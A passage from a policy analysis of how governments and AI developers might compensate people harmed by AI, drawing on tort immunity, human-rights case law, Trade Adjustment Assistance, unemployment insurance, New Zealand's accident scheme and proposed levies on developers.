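People who sue the federal government for careless regulation face a further obstacle, because the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them sue over many kinds of negligence by federal employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fire on an airliner that federal inspectors had approved after only spot-checking the manufacturer's work, because how closely to inspect each aircraft was a policy choice about how to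 use a limited staff. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court allowed a family to sue after their baby caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without receiving test results that its rules required.

An AI regulator that could choose which models to test would probably be immune, like the aircraft inspectors, but one that approved a model without a test required by law might not be. Legislators can therefore make a regulator easier to sue by giving it specific instructions, although specific instructions about AI may soon be out of date.

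Victims are in a better position when the government's own system harms them. Using its MiDAS software, Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud and seized wages and tax refunds from some of them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Positive obligations in Europe

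European governments have a general duty to protect people from dangers created by private parties. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries, has derived this duty from the rights to life and to private and family life. Lawyers call such duties positive obligations because they require a government to act as well as refrain from abuse.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) summarises the duty in environmental cases. Governments must regulate a dangerous activity according to its particular risks, including its licensing, operation and supervision. They must also enforce the rules and give people the information they need to assess the danger. But governments have wide discretion over how to do this, and the Court will not impose a disproportionate burden on authorities with limited resources and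 other priorities.

These cases could help the patients in case C, who can't prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. In an earlier case about air pollution in Georgia, the Court applied the right to private life even while assuming that the pollution had caused no measurable damage to residents' health, because it could have made them more vulnerable to illness. A chatbot that raises the rate of a serious injury arguably makes its users more vulnerable too, although the Court would have to extend its reasoning from pollution to AI.

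The Swiss case involved an even more diffuse harm. Four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members, whose average age was 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They had evidence that heatwaves were especially dangerous for older women. The Court rejected the four individual complaints because belonging to a vulnerable group wasn't enough. Each woman had to show that climate change affected her with particular intensity and that she had a pressing need for individual protection. But the Court allowed the association to complain on its members' behalf and found that Switzerland had violated their rights.

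An association of chatbot users might therefore succeed where each of the 1,100 patients would fail, but it probably wouldn't win them any money. The Swiss association hadn't asked for damages, and the Court ordered Switzerland to pay only €80,000 towards its legal costs. The Court does award compensation to identifiable victims. In 2004, for example, it ordered Turkey to compensate a man who had lost nine relatives in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that officials knew was dangerous.

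The Court also left Switzerland to choose its own climate measures. According to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*, a committee representing the member governments supervises what Switzerland does. Two months after the judgment, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The committee can keep asking Switzerland to do more, but it can't pass a Swiss climate law.

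### International law and the AI convention

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between countries, took a similar approach to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025. It said governments must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. A government that fails to do so may have to compensate the countries it injures. The government's wrong is its failure to regulate, so it isn't automatically responsible for everything its companies emit. To be compensated, a country must prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that failure and its losses.

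Lawyers could make a comparable argument in case D if one country allowed a developer to release dangerous agents that disabled another country's hospitals. But the opinion isn't binding, and the ICJ can decide a dispute between governments only if both have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China's current government has never given one. Most leading AI developers are in these two countries.

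The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which aren't binding, separate the duties of governments from those of companies. Under them, companies should help to repair any harm to human rights that they cause or contribute to. Governments should make sure that victims have access to an effective remedy, for example through a court or a complaints body. On this view, a government can owe people a way to obtain redress without owing them the money itself.

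The Council of Europe (2024) included a similar duty in the first binding international treaty on AI. Article 14 requires governments to provide "accessible and effective remedies" for human-rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that their other international obligations require it, and only in ways consistent with their own legal systems. The article also says that, at a minimum, people affected by an AI system should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will receive compensation.

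The treaty would do little for the call-centre workers because it "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). A wrongful charge of $40 probably wouldn't count as a human-rights violation. Cases C and D involve danger to life and health, but the treaty lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices. Norway will apply the treaty's main duties to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, which lets people complain to regulators but gives them no right to damages.

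The treaty is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, including the United States. As of October 2026, only the EU, which isn't a member of the Council of Europe, had ratified the treaty.

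### Would governments regulate better if they had to pay?

Courts rarely force a government to compensate people for harm that a private company caused. A legislature could still take on that duty, and one argument for doing so is that it would improve regulation, because a government that must pay for AI accidents saves money by preventing them.

In case D, a government guarantee would have an expected cost of $700 million a year, and the safety controls would halve it. The government could require the controls by law and leave the developer to pay for them. Even a government that cared only about its own budget would therefore have good reason to require them.

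Space law provides some support for this argument. Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable for damage on the ground from any rocket that takes off from its territory, including a private company's. The United States and Britain license private launches and generally require the companies to carry insurance. They might have done so without the treaty, since rockets are dangerous and have military uses, but the treaty gave them a financial reason as well.

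However, "the government" in this argument is a single decision-maker that writes the rules and bears the cost. In a real government, a regulator might decide not to require the controls, while a finance ministry would pay the victims with taxpayers' money. Lawsuits against American police are an extreme example. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases. Their employers paid almost all the rest.

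Taxpayers bear the cost of public redress but may not notice it. If the US government refunded the $80 million in case B, 2 million users would each recover $40, at a cost of about 24 cents for each of the country's 340 million people. Someone who wouldn't sue over $40 is unlikely to change her vote over 24 cents. Public payment can therefore compensate victims of diffuse harm while creating another diffuse loss, too small for most taxpayers to act on.

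The delay is at least as serious. Without the controls, the chance of a disaster in case D is 2% a year, so a minister who serves for four years has about a 92% chance of leaving office before one happens. But if the developer threatens to move abroad because of the controls, the minister has to deal with that immediately.

American savings and loan associations show what can happen when a government both regulates an industry and promises to cover its losses. In the 1980s the government insured deposits at these lenders, so it had a strong reason to close failing ones before their losses grew. But closing them meant paying depositors at once, and the insurance fund didn't have enough money. Regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and some took bigger risks in the hope of recovering. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, economists at the federal agency that insures bank deposits, later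 estimated that the crisis had cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

A government can also save money by paying fewer people. In case C it could avoid a bill for 100 injuries by not collecting the statistics that would reveal them. The agency that pays claims should therefore probably not also decide whether AI has increased injuries.

In case A, the incentive could even make regulation worse. Suppose the government taxes wages and profits at 25%. It would lose $150 million in tax on the workers' wages and collect $112.5 million on the extra profits of the employers and the developer. That would leave it $37.5 million worse off before it paid anyone, and $637.5 million worse off if it also compensated the workers in full. Society as a whole would gain from the model, but much of the gain goes to customers as lower prices and doesn't appear in the government's budget. A government that looked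 only at its budget would therefore keep the model off the market.

Many governments are tempted to do the opposite, because they want AI companies to invest in their country. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics warns in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that public compensation schemes could leave the profits of AI in private hands while the public bears the losses, and could start a "race to the bottom" in regulation. A government might attract a developer with weak rules and a promise to pay for accidents, and leave a later government to keep the promise.

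The best reply is that governments want investment whether or not they owe redress. If they owe nothing, weak regulation costs their budgets much less. A duty to pay at least gives them a financial reason to regulate more strictly, and legislators can make the cost appear in budgets sooner. Since the early 1990s, US federal agencies have had to budget for the expected cost of a loan guarantee when they issue it, instead of waiting for borrowers to default. A similar rule in case D would add a cost of $700 million to this year's budget, or $350 million if the government required the controls. The saving would appear while officials were still in office, although they might be tempted to underestimate the risk.

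Legislators can also limit officials' power to delay. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress required regulators to intervene once a bank's capital fell below set levels. An AI law could require a regulator to investigate or suspend a model when a particular injury became much more common among its users. A duty to pay might improve regulation somewhat if combined with rules like these, but otherwise it is mainly a way to compensate victims.

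Whether it is fair to make taxpayers pay depends on the case. In case A, nobody did anything wrong and taxpayers are also customers who benefit from cheaper services, so it is reasonable to ask them to help the people who lost their jobs. In cases B and D, taxpayers would be paying for a developer's mistakes, so the objection to charging them is much stronger unless the government can collect the money from the developer.

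### Countries that host no developer

Everything so far assumes that the government can tax the people who gain from AI. Suppose instead that the employers, their customers and the developer in case A are all outside the call-centre workers' country. This could realistically happen in the Philippines, where well over a million people work in call centres and other outsourced services. The workers' government can't tax any of the gains. At the same 25% rate, it loses $150 million in tax on wages just when 20,000 people need its help.

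The government also couldn't recover the money in court, because nobody has wronged the workers. An injury may give grounds to sue, but the government or the victims still have to find someone they can sue. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the victims can sue the local firm, which may have little money. Whether they could also sue the American developer is unsettled. In 2023 an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but he didn't go ahead. Even in that simple case, with one victim and a known developer, it was unclear which country's courts and laws would apply.

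Large markets have some leverage over foreign developers. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation from the company that imported its product or represents it in the EU. A small country could pass the same law, but a developer might then stop selling there.

A government can also bring a claim for its citizens, as India did after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984. India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. An American judge sent the case to India. The government had sought about $3 billion, but in 1989 it settled for $470 million. Two years later India's Supreme Court told the government to make up any shortfall and to buy insurance for people who might fall ill later. In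 2023 the court found that the government had never bought the insurance.

Victims have even less chance against the government of the country where the developer is based. Six young people in Portugal brought a similar claim over climate change against Portugal and 32 other countries. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* explains that the judges found no grounds for making the other 32 governments answerable to people in Portugal. They also rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants hadn't first gone to the Portuguese courts.

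Tran therefore looks at international funds that could pay victims wherever they live. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an international scheme compensated people in poorer countries for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. Tran thinks such payments suit AI because fault and causation are so hard to prove. Deciding who should fund them is harder. Governments had a strong reason to support vaccination, which protects the public, but most AI development is commercial and doesn't clearly benefit everyone in the same way. Tran finds the case for public money stronger when a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, for example by deploying an AI system itself.

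The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents among mainly European countries, provides another model. A reactor operator's insurance provides at least €700 million in compensation, the operator's government provides €500 million, and the member governments together provide €300 million. Victims can claim without proving fault, and all their claims go to the operator. €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of the loss in case D, but a similar scheme would give victims abroad a definite place to claim.

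Tran points out that minimum payments like these could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. A separate nuclear treaty, the Vienna Convention, lets each country set its own limits. But for decades, an accident in a country that belonged to one treaty didn't necessarily create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. Governments also disagreed about whether countries with few or no reactors should help pay for accidents in countries with many. A country that uses AI but doesn't develop it could reasonably object to paying an equal share into a global AI fund for the same reason.

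It would also matter which company had to pay. Reactor operators are usually large companies that control the dangerous equipment. The closest equivalent in AI might be the deployer, which in a poorer country could be a start-up with few assets and little control over the model. Making the developer pay would help victims more, but a treaty requiring this would need the support of the countries where developers are based. Tran doubts that rival powers such as the United States and China would readily agree to one, and doesn't propose a specific institution.

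## How adjustment assistance and social insurance work in practice

A government that decides to help the call-centre workers in case A still has to find them, check their claims and pay them. The United States spent 60 years trying to do this for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme (TAA) began in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that the people hurt by imports shouldn't bear the whole cost.

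Officials approved none of the 26 applications for trade adjustment assistance they received in the program's first six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

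### From petition to payment

A worker couldn't simply apply for TAA. In the programme's later years, the process had five steps:

1. At least three workers, their union, their employer or a state agency filed a petition with the US Department of Labor within a year of the layoffs.
2. An investigator decided, usually within 60 days, whether trade had caused the layoffs. A workplace qualified if imports had cut its sales, if the company had moved production abroad, or if it was a supplier or customer of another affected firm.
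3. If the department certified the petition, it covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace from about a year before the petition until two years after the decision.
4. The US state's employment agency got a list of names from the employer, wrote to the workers and checked whether each one was eligible.
5. Workers who enrolled could get free training, often for two years or more. Once their ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, they could also receive weekly payments of the same size, usually on condition that they trained full-time.

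The second step was much easier for workers than a lawsuit. They didn't have to show that anyone had done wrong, investigators could subpoena the company's records, and one decision covered a whole workplace for about three years.

Many workers still did not receive benefits. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, report that the department certified 60.6% of petitions over the programme's life. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit. Other estimates of take-up range from 25% to 45%. If half of eligible workers received benefits, about 30% of the workers named in petitions would have received them. Workers for whom nobody filed a petition received nothing.

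### The programme since 2022

TAA lost its legal authority to accept new workers on July 1, 2022. People already receiving benefits could keep them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). But workers whose petitions had succeeded lost their benefits if their employer dismissed them after that date. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee among those affected.

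Petitions for adjustment assistance kept arriving, and by March 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor had 1,147 of them, covering 192,296 workers, but no power to investigate any. Some concern call-centre companies, including 290 workers at Teleperformance and 286 at Concentrix in Georgia. The department shut down its online petition system in May 2025, and as of September 2026 it still couldn't certify anyone.

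The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Linda Sánchez published in March 2026, would restore Trade Adjustment Assistance and let a single worker file a petition. The programme is the main American model for helping workers displaced by AI, but it will help almost no one until Congress passes this bill or a similar one.

### Did training help?

Researchers disagree about whether TAA helped the workers it reached. The best-known evaluation, by the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, followed workers from 25 US states whose petitions succeeded in 2005–2006. The researchers compared them with people of similar age, education, past earnings and location who had claimed unemployment benefit but weren't eligible for TAA.

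Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) participants earned less than comparison workers for the first two years, mainly because so many were in training. By the fourth year they had caught up or were still earning $3,300 a year less, depending on the comparison group. Their total income over the four years was lower, even including the extra payments. Only 37% of the employed participants who had trained for an occupation were working in it. Leibenluft quotes the evaluation's estimate that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant.

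D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge that the timing was unlucky, because about half the trainees finished after the Great Recession began, whereas many in the comparison group had found jobs before it. Participants may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Workers who expect to find another job quickly, for example, have less reason to enrol in two years of training.

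Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) on about 300,000 workers by using differences in how often investigators approved petitions. Some approved far more than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers depending on who handled their case. Workers who got TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more than the others. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, possibly because the skills went out of date.

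Hyman's result is more convincing because it depends partly on chance assignment and covers a longer period. It also suggests training was only a moderately good investment, with an estimated annual return to society of 0% to 9.1%. The study mostly covers stand-alone manufacturing plants in rural areas, so call-centre workers might do better or worse. If AI keeps improving, their new skills might lose value sooner than the factory workers' did.

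### Wage insurance

Training suits some workers badly, especially those close to retirement. TAA therefore offered wage insurance to people aged 50 and over, which topped up their pay if they took a worse-paid job. It covered half the difference between the old wage, w₀, and the new one, w, so a worker's income became

w + ½(w₀ − w).

The payments lasted up to two years and couldn't exceed $10,000 in total. Suppose a 55-year-old in case A who earned $40,000 a year spends three months out of work and then takes a job at $30,000. After two years in the new job, she would have lost $30,000 in total, of which wage insurance would replace $10,000.

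Hyman, Kovak and Leive used data on 76,500 workers to compare those who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those who were just under. Some other rules, such as those for disability benefits, also change at 50, so they estimated the effect of those rules from workers whose Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions had failed and subtracted it from the difference between the two groups.

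Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Not counting the top-up, they earned over $18,000 more in four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs. The government recovered more in taxes and saved benefits than it paid out.

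This is the best result for any part of TAA, but the scheme was small. Just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. If a government insured millions of workers, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. Wage insurance also does nothing for someone who can't find a job, so it would be least useful if AI made work scarce.

### TAA and competition from China

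Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was far too small for the losses that trade caused, whatever it did for its participants. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Leibenluft notes that TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and that fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared areas of the United States whose industries faced different levels of Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, household income fell by nearly $500 a year for each working-age adult. Public benefits rose by about $58 per person, of which Trade Adjustment Assistance supplied only about 23 cents. Most of the increase came from medical, disability and retirement benefits, which are unrelated to trade. The increase still left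 most of the lost income uncompensated.

### Unemployment benefits

Workers can claim unemployment insurance without proving why their employer cut their jobs. A call-centre worker needs to show that she lost her job through no fault of her own, has worked long enough and is looking for work. She can qualify whether her employer replaced her with AI, moved the work abroad or lost a contract.

American unemployment insurance reaches only a minority of unemployed people, as Cramer and Nunn (2026) explain in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs*. They attribute this partly to states that have shortened how long they pay benefits. By MishTalk's count in 2026, 1.788 million of 7.373 million unemployed people were receiving benefits, or about 24%. In the least generous state, the share is below 9%, according to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience*.

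Some unemployed people aren't eligible for unemployment insurance because they have just entered the workforce, left a job voluntarily or used up their benefits. Others never apply. Fortune reports that nearly 75% of unemployed people didn't apply in 2022, and that experts think this is still true.

### What the workers in case A would receive

Under current law, the 20,000 call-centre workers would have only unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau puts the average government benefit in 2024 at $1,015 a month, and most US states pay it for up to 26 weeks, so a worker who collected it for the full period would receive about $6,090.

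If Congress created a version of TAA for AI, its income support might resemble the old programme's, which the Department of Labor puts at an average of $23,000 per worker. The table applies these amounts to case A:

| Scheme | Workers paid | Total paid | Share of the $600 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, a quarter receive it | 5,000 | $30 million | 5% |
| Unemployment insurance, everyone receives it | 20,000 | $122 million | 20% |
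| AI version of TAA, 60% certified and 25% take-up | 3,000 | $69 million | 12% |
| AI version of TAA, 60% certified and 50% take-up | 6,000 | $138 million | 23% |
| AI version of TAA, all certified and 50% take-up | 10,000 | $230 million | 38% |

The call-centre workers would probably do better than the first row suggests, because people who have just lost steady jobs are more likely to qualify than the average unemployed person. The Census figure, which comes from a survey, may also be too low, but doubling it would raise the first row only to 10%. The 60% certification rate is an average over many employers. If all 20,000 worked for one company at one site, either all of them would qualify or none would.

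Workers used up their unemployment benefit before TAA's own payments began, so the 6,000 people in the fourth row would collect about $29,000 each, almost their whole $30,000 loss. The other 14,000 would get unemployment benefit or nothing. TAA therefore fell short mainly by compensating too few workers, rather than by paying them too little. The payments could also increase the loss, since workers generally had to stay in training to keep receiving them.

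TAA was also slow. Participation didn't peak until the third quarter after workers claimed unemployment benefits, by which time someone without savings could have fallen badly behind on rent.

### Can anyone tell which jobs AI has eliminated?

Under a version of TAA for AI, officials would need to decide which layoffs AI had caused. This was already hard with trade. Hyman and colleagues say investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, even though they could examine import records and company accounts. Hyman's study showed that some workers won or lost benefits by luck, depending on which investigator they got.

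AI leaves fewer public records than imports do. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds no consensus on how AI has affected jobs so far, partly because many other things affect employment at the same time. Companies' explanations for layoffs don't settle whether AI caused them. Meta cited its shift towards AI when it dismissed about 8,000 people in May 2026, but critics accuse technology companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A company may also cut staff to pay for its spending on AI, without using AI to do the work of those it dismissed.

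Other evidence suggests that AI affects groups in ways that would be hard to trace to individuals. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study occupations exposed to AI, including customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Even if AI caused all of this, nobody could say which young people would otherwise have had jobs, which is the same difficulty as in case C. Many of them may never have been hired, so a programme for people who lose their jobs would miss them.

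The benefit could make evidence about what caused a layoff less reliable. Workers and employers both have a reason to blame AI for every layoff if taxpayers fund the benefit, but employers have a reason to deny that AI was involved if they have to contribute.

The Century Foundation has proposed a partial solution, in which the Department of Labor would keep a list of occupations that automation affects and use it when deciding claims. The list would make decisions faster and more consistent, but it would also cover people who lost their jobs for other reasons. If 100,000 call-centre workers lost their jobs in the same year and AI was responsible for 20,000 of the losses, giving all 100,000 workers $23,000 each would cost $2.3 billion, compared with $460 million for the 20,000 alone.

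That extra spending isn't necessarily wasted, since the other 80,000 also need help. Leibenluft argues that most support should go to displaced workers regardless of the cause, with extra help for those who face unusual difficulties because of AI. He points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker much more help than a low-paid one merely because AI took the first worker's job.

### Marinescu's two-tier plan

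Nobody knows whether AI will displace a modest number of workers briefly or leave millions permanently without work. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes two programmes to cover both possibilities.

AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It is meant to help them move into other jobs, so it depends on those jobs existing. The Digital Dividend would be a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce throughout the economy, the government could raise it to a substantial guaranteed income. Marinescu notes that the usual concern about generous benefits, that they discourage people from working, matters less when there is little work to find.

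The first programme is much better suited to case A, although the government would still have to identify the workers. The dividend avoids that problem, but it divides the money among so many people that each receives little. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a year each would cost $340 billion, and the 20,000 call-centre workers would receive $20 million of that, about 3% of their loss. The dividend's main advantage is that the government would already have a way to pay everyone if mass unemployment arrived suddenly.

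### Automatic triggers

TAA's history suggests that letting Congress decide when to expand the payments is risky, because the programme grew and shrank with the politics of trade deals. An automatic trigger would instead increase benefits whenever a chosen statistic passed a set level. American unemployment insurance already has one. In its basic form, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment among insured workers reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its level in the previous two years.

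*Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of policy ideas from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a related proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning. Their Automation Adjustment Assistance would start with about $700 million a year, similar to the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and grow or shrink with the amount of displacement. TAA spent about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, $700 million would pay for about 26,000 people a year, which is enough for case A but not for several such cases at once.

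How well a trigger works depends on the statistic it uses. Measuring displacement by AI requires the evidence that is missing. General unemployment is easy to measure, but the 20,000 workers in case A are about 0.01% of the American labour force, so their layoffs wouldn't noticeably change the national rate. A local trigger might respond if they all lived in the same town. Triggers are therefore more useful for mass unemployment, which Marinescu's second programme is meant for, while workers in smaller layoffs need a benefit they can claim at any time.

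### New Zealand's accident scheme

Social insurance can cover injuries as well as lost jobs, and New Zealand has gone furthest in using it instead of lawsuits. Since 1974 a public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered everyone in the country, including children and tourists, for accidental injuries. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and replaces 80% of lost earnings after the first week. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation, although courts can still award punitive damages in extreme cases.

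Each year, New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme accepts about 2 million claims, in a country of just over 5 million people, and costs more than NZ$6 billion. Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson's *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* (2006) put administration at about 10% of spending, compared with 50–60% in systems where patients sue over medical injuries.

The scheme covers accidents but not most illnesses, so a person who loses a leg in a crash gets far more help than a person who loses one to diabetes. It covers mental injury only in limited circumstances and doesn't cover purely financial loss. The workers in case A and the users in case B would therefore get nothing from it.

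In case C, the result depends on the kind of injury. If it were an accidental physical injury, all 1,100 people could claim, whatever the cause. Compensating them all in full would cost $121 million, including $110 million for injuries that would have happened anyway. But if the chatbot's bad advice had let an illness get worse, they would probably get nothing, because the scheme covers harm from medical treatment only when a registered health professional is responsible for it.

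The evidence on safety is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia cite research that found more road deaths after New Zealand restricted lawsuits. In *Deterrence in Tort and No-Fault* (1985), law professor Craig Brown found no sign that people drove less carefully after the change. The country had lowered its speed limits only months earlier because of the oil crisis, which makes any comparison difficult.

New Zealand's record on workplace safety is more worrying. After explosions at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010, an official taskforce found that workplace deaths were about twice as common as in Australia. It blamed weak regulation, among other causes, and the government created a new safety agency. A country that gives up lawsuits depends more heavily on its regulators, though the taskforce's findings don't show that the ban on lawsuits caused the deaths.

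A ban on lawsuits would weaken deterrence only slightly in case C, because the 1,100 claims would fail under ordinary rules anyway. The scheme could even improve safety there, since a single insurer that handles nearly every injury claim in a country is well placed to notice that a particular injury has risen from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. The ban would do more harm where lawsuits can succeed, such as when a family has a record of what a chatbot told their child.

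### Effects on developers

None of these schemes charges developers for the harm they cause, unless the law adds a levy or a way to recover the money. They give the developers in cases B, C and D no new reason to test their models. In case A, public payments can affect only how many employers automate and how quickly.

Support for displaced workers could either encourage or discourage automation. Hyman warns that once a workplace had qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its managers might lay off more people, knowing that the government would look after them. A similar programme for AI could increase demand for developers' products. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, however, payments to displaced workers would reduce excessive automation because those workers would keep spending.

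Payments can also reduce political opposition. Leibenluft describes Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 US election, which found that voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had refused more workers' TAA applications. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for protection from imports.

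With less opposition, developers would face fewer restrictions on automation, which is good if the automation is worth having and the workers are compensated. But American unions came to call TAA "burial insurance", and Leibenluft argues that politicians used it as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have saved jobs. If a government allowed rapid automation in exchange for a similar promise to compensate workers and then let the programme lapse, the workers would lose both their jobs and the compensation.

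## Charging developers for a public scheme

A government can compensate displaced workers and charge AI developers for the cost. The call-centre workers in case A would apply to a public office for a set benefit, without suing anyone, and developers would pay a yearly levy into the scheme. The decision about who pays the workers is then separate from the decision about who bears the cost.

Suppose two developers each have $10 billion of annual revenue. A 3% levy would take $300 million from each, enough together to cover the workers' $600 million loss. If revenue fell to $8 billion each, the levy would raise only $480 million, and the law would have to specify whether benefits fall by a fifth or the treasury covers the $120 million shortfall. That provision may matter more to the workers than who pays the levy.

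### What each kind of levy discourages

A levy's base is whatever the government measures to work out what each company owes. Companies can reduce their bills by doing less of it, so the base determines what the levy discourages. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on everything from data centres' water use to layoffs. Five bases are the most relevant here:

| Base | Who pays first | What it discourages | Main weakness |
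|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | Developers | Selling any kind of AI | Treats harmful and harmless products alike |
| Tokens, the units of text a model processes | Developers or their customers | Heavy use and long answers | Tokens are a poor measure of jobs replaced |
| Computing power | Developers and data-centre operators | Training and running large models | An efficient model can replace as many workers and pay less |
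| Layoffs | Employers | Dismissing workers, and perhaps hiring them | Misses people whom employers never hire |
| Measured risk | Developers | Releasing dangerous models | Somebody has to measure the risk |

The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that AI replaces some workers and helps others, which is a problem for all of the first three bases. Under each of them, a hospital that uses a model to help its nurses would pay at the same rate as a call centre that uses one to replace its staff.

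A fixed tax per token is also awkward because token prices can fall quickly. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, they fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years. A tax of $1 per million tokens would be 10% of a $10 price, but 2,000% of the price after one 200-fold fall. Taxing a percentage of the tokens' value avoids this problem.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would charge for "computational processing" but measure it in units of 10 kilobytes of data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out. Three minutes of speech at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 1,400 kilobytes, and the same words as text take up less than 3. A call centre whose AI spoke to customers could therefore generate about 500 times as many taxable units as one whose AI typed the same answers, even if both replaced the same number of workers.

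Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing the computing power used for training discourages the work that makes models better, and raises less money as training becomes more efficient. The economist Simon Johnson, however, describes a tax on computing power as "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

Measured risk is in principle the best basis for a levy, because a developer can lower its bill only by becoming safer or appearing safer. American deposit insurance shows how such a levy can weaken. Since 1993, riskier banks have paid higher premiums. But a 1996 law stopped the insurer from charging well-run banks while its fund was above a target, and most banks paid nothing for the next decade. The fund's balance fell below zero in 2009.

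### Corrective taxes and liability

A corrective tax is a tax set equal to the harm an activity causes. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares such taxes with strict liability. A firm owes the tax even if its victims never sue, but the government must set the tax before any harm happens, based on what it can observe. It can tax an oil tanker on the amount of oil the ship carries, but it may not know how strong the hull is or how well the owner has trained the crew.

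Suppose a firm pays a tax of t on each unit of its activity, z, and spends x per unit on care. It maximises

b(z) − z(x + t),

where b(z) is its gain from the activity. Care costs money and doesn't reduce the tax, so the firm takes none. The best tax is then p(0)h, the expected harm from a careless firm. It leads the firm to carry on the right amount of an activity that is more dangerous than it needs to be. If firms differ in how dangerous they are, a single tax at the average level also discourages the safe ones too much and the dangerous ones too little.

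Liability avoids both problems but weakens as victims become less likely to sue. Shavell finds that it works better than the tax if the chance of a lawsuit, q, is above some threshold, and that using both is best. A firm that loses in court should pay for all the harm, and the tax should cover only the expected harm that escapes suit:

(1 − q)p(x)h.

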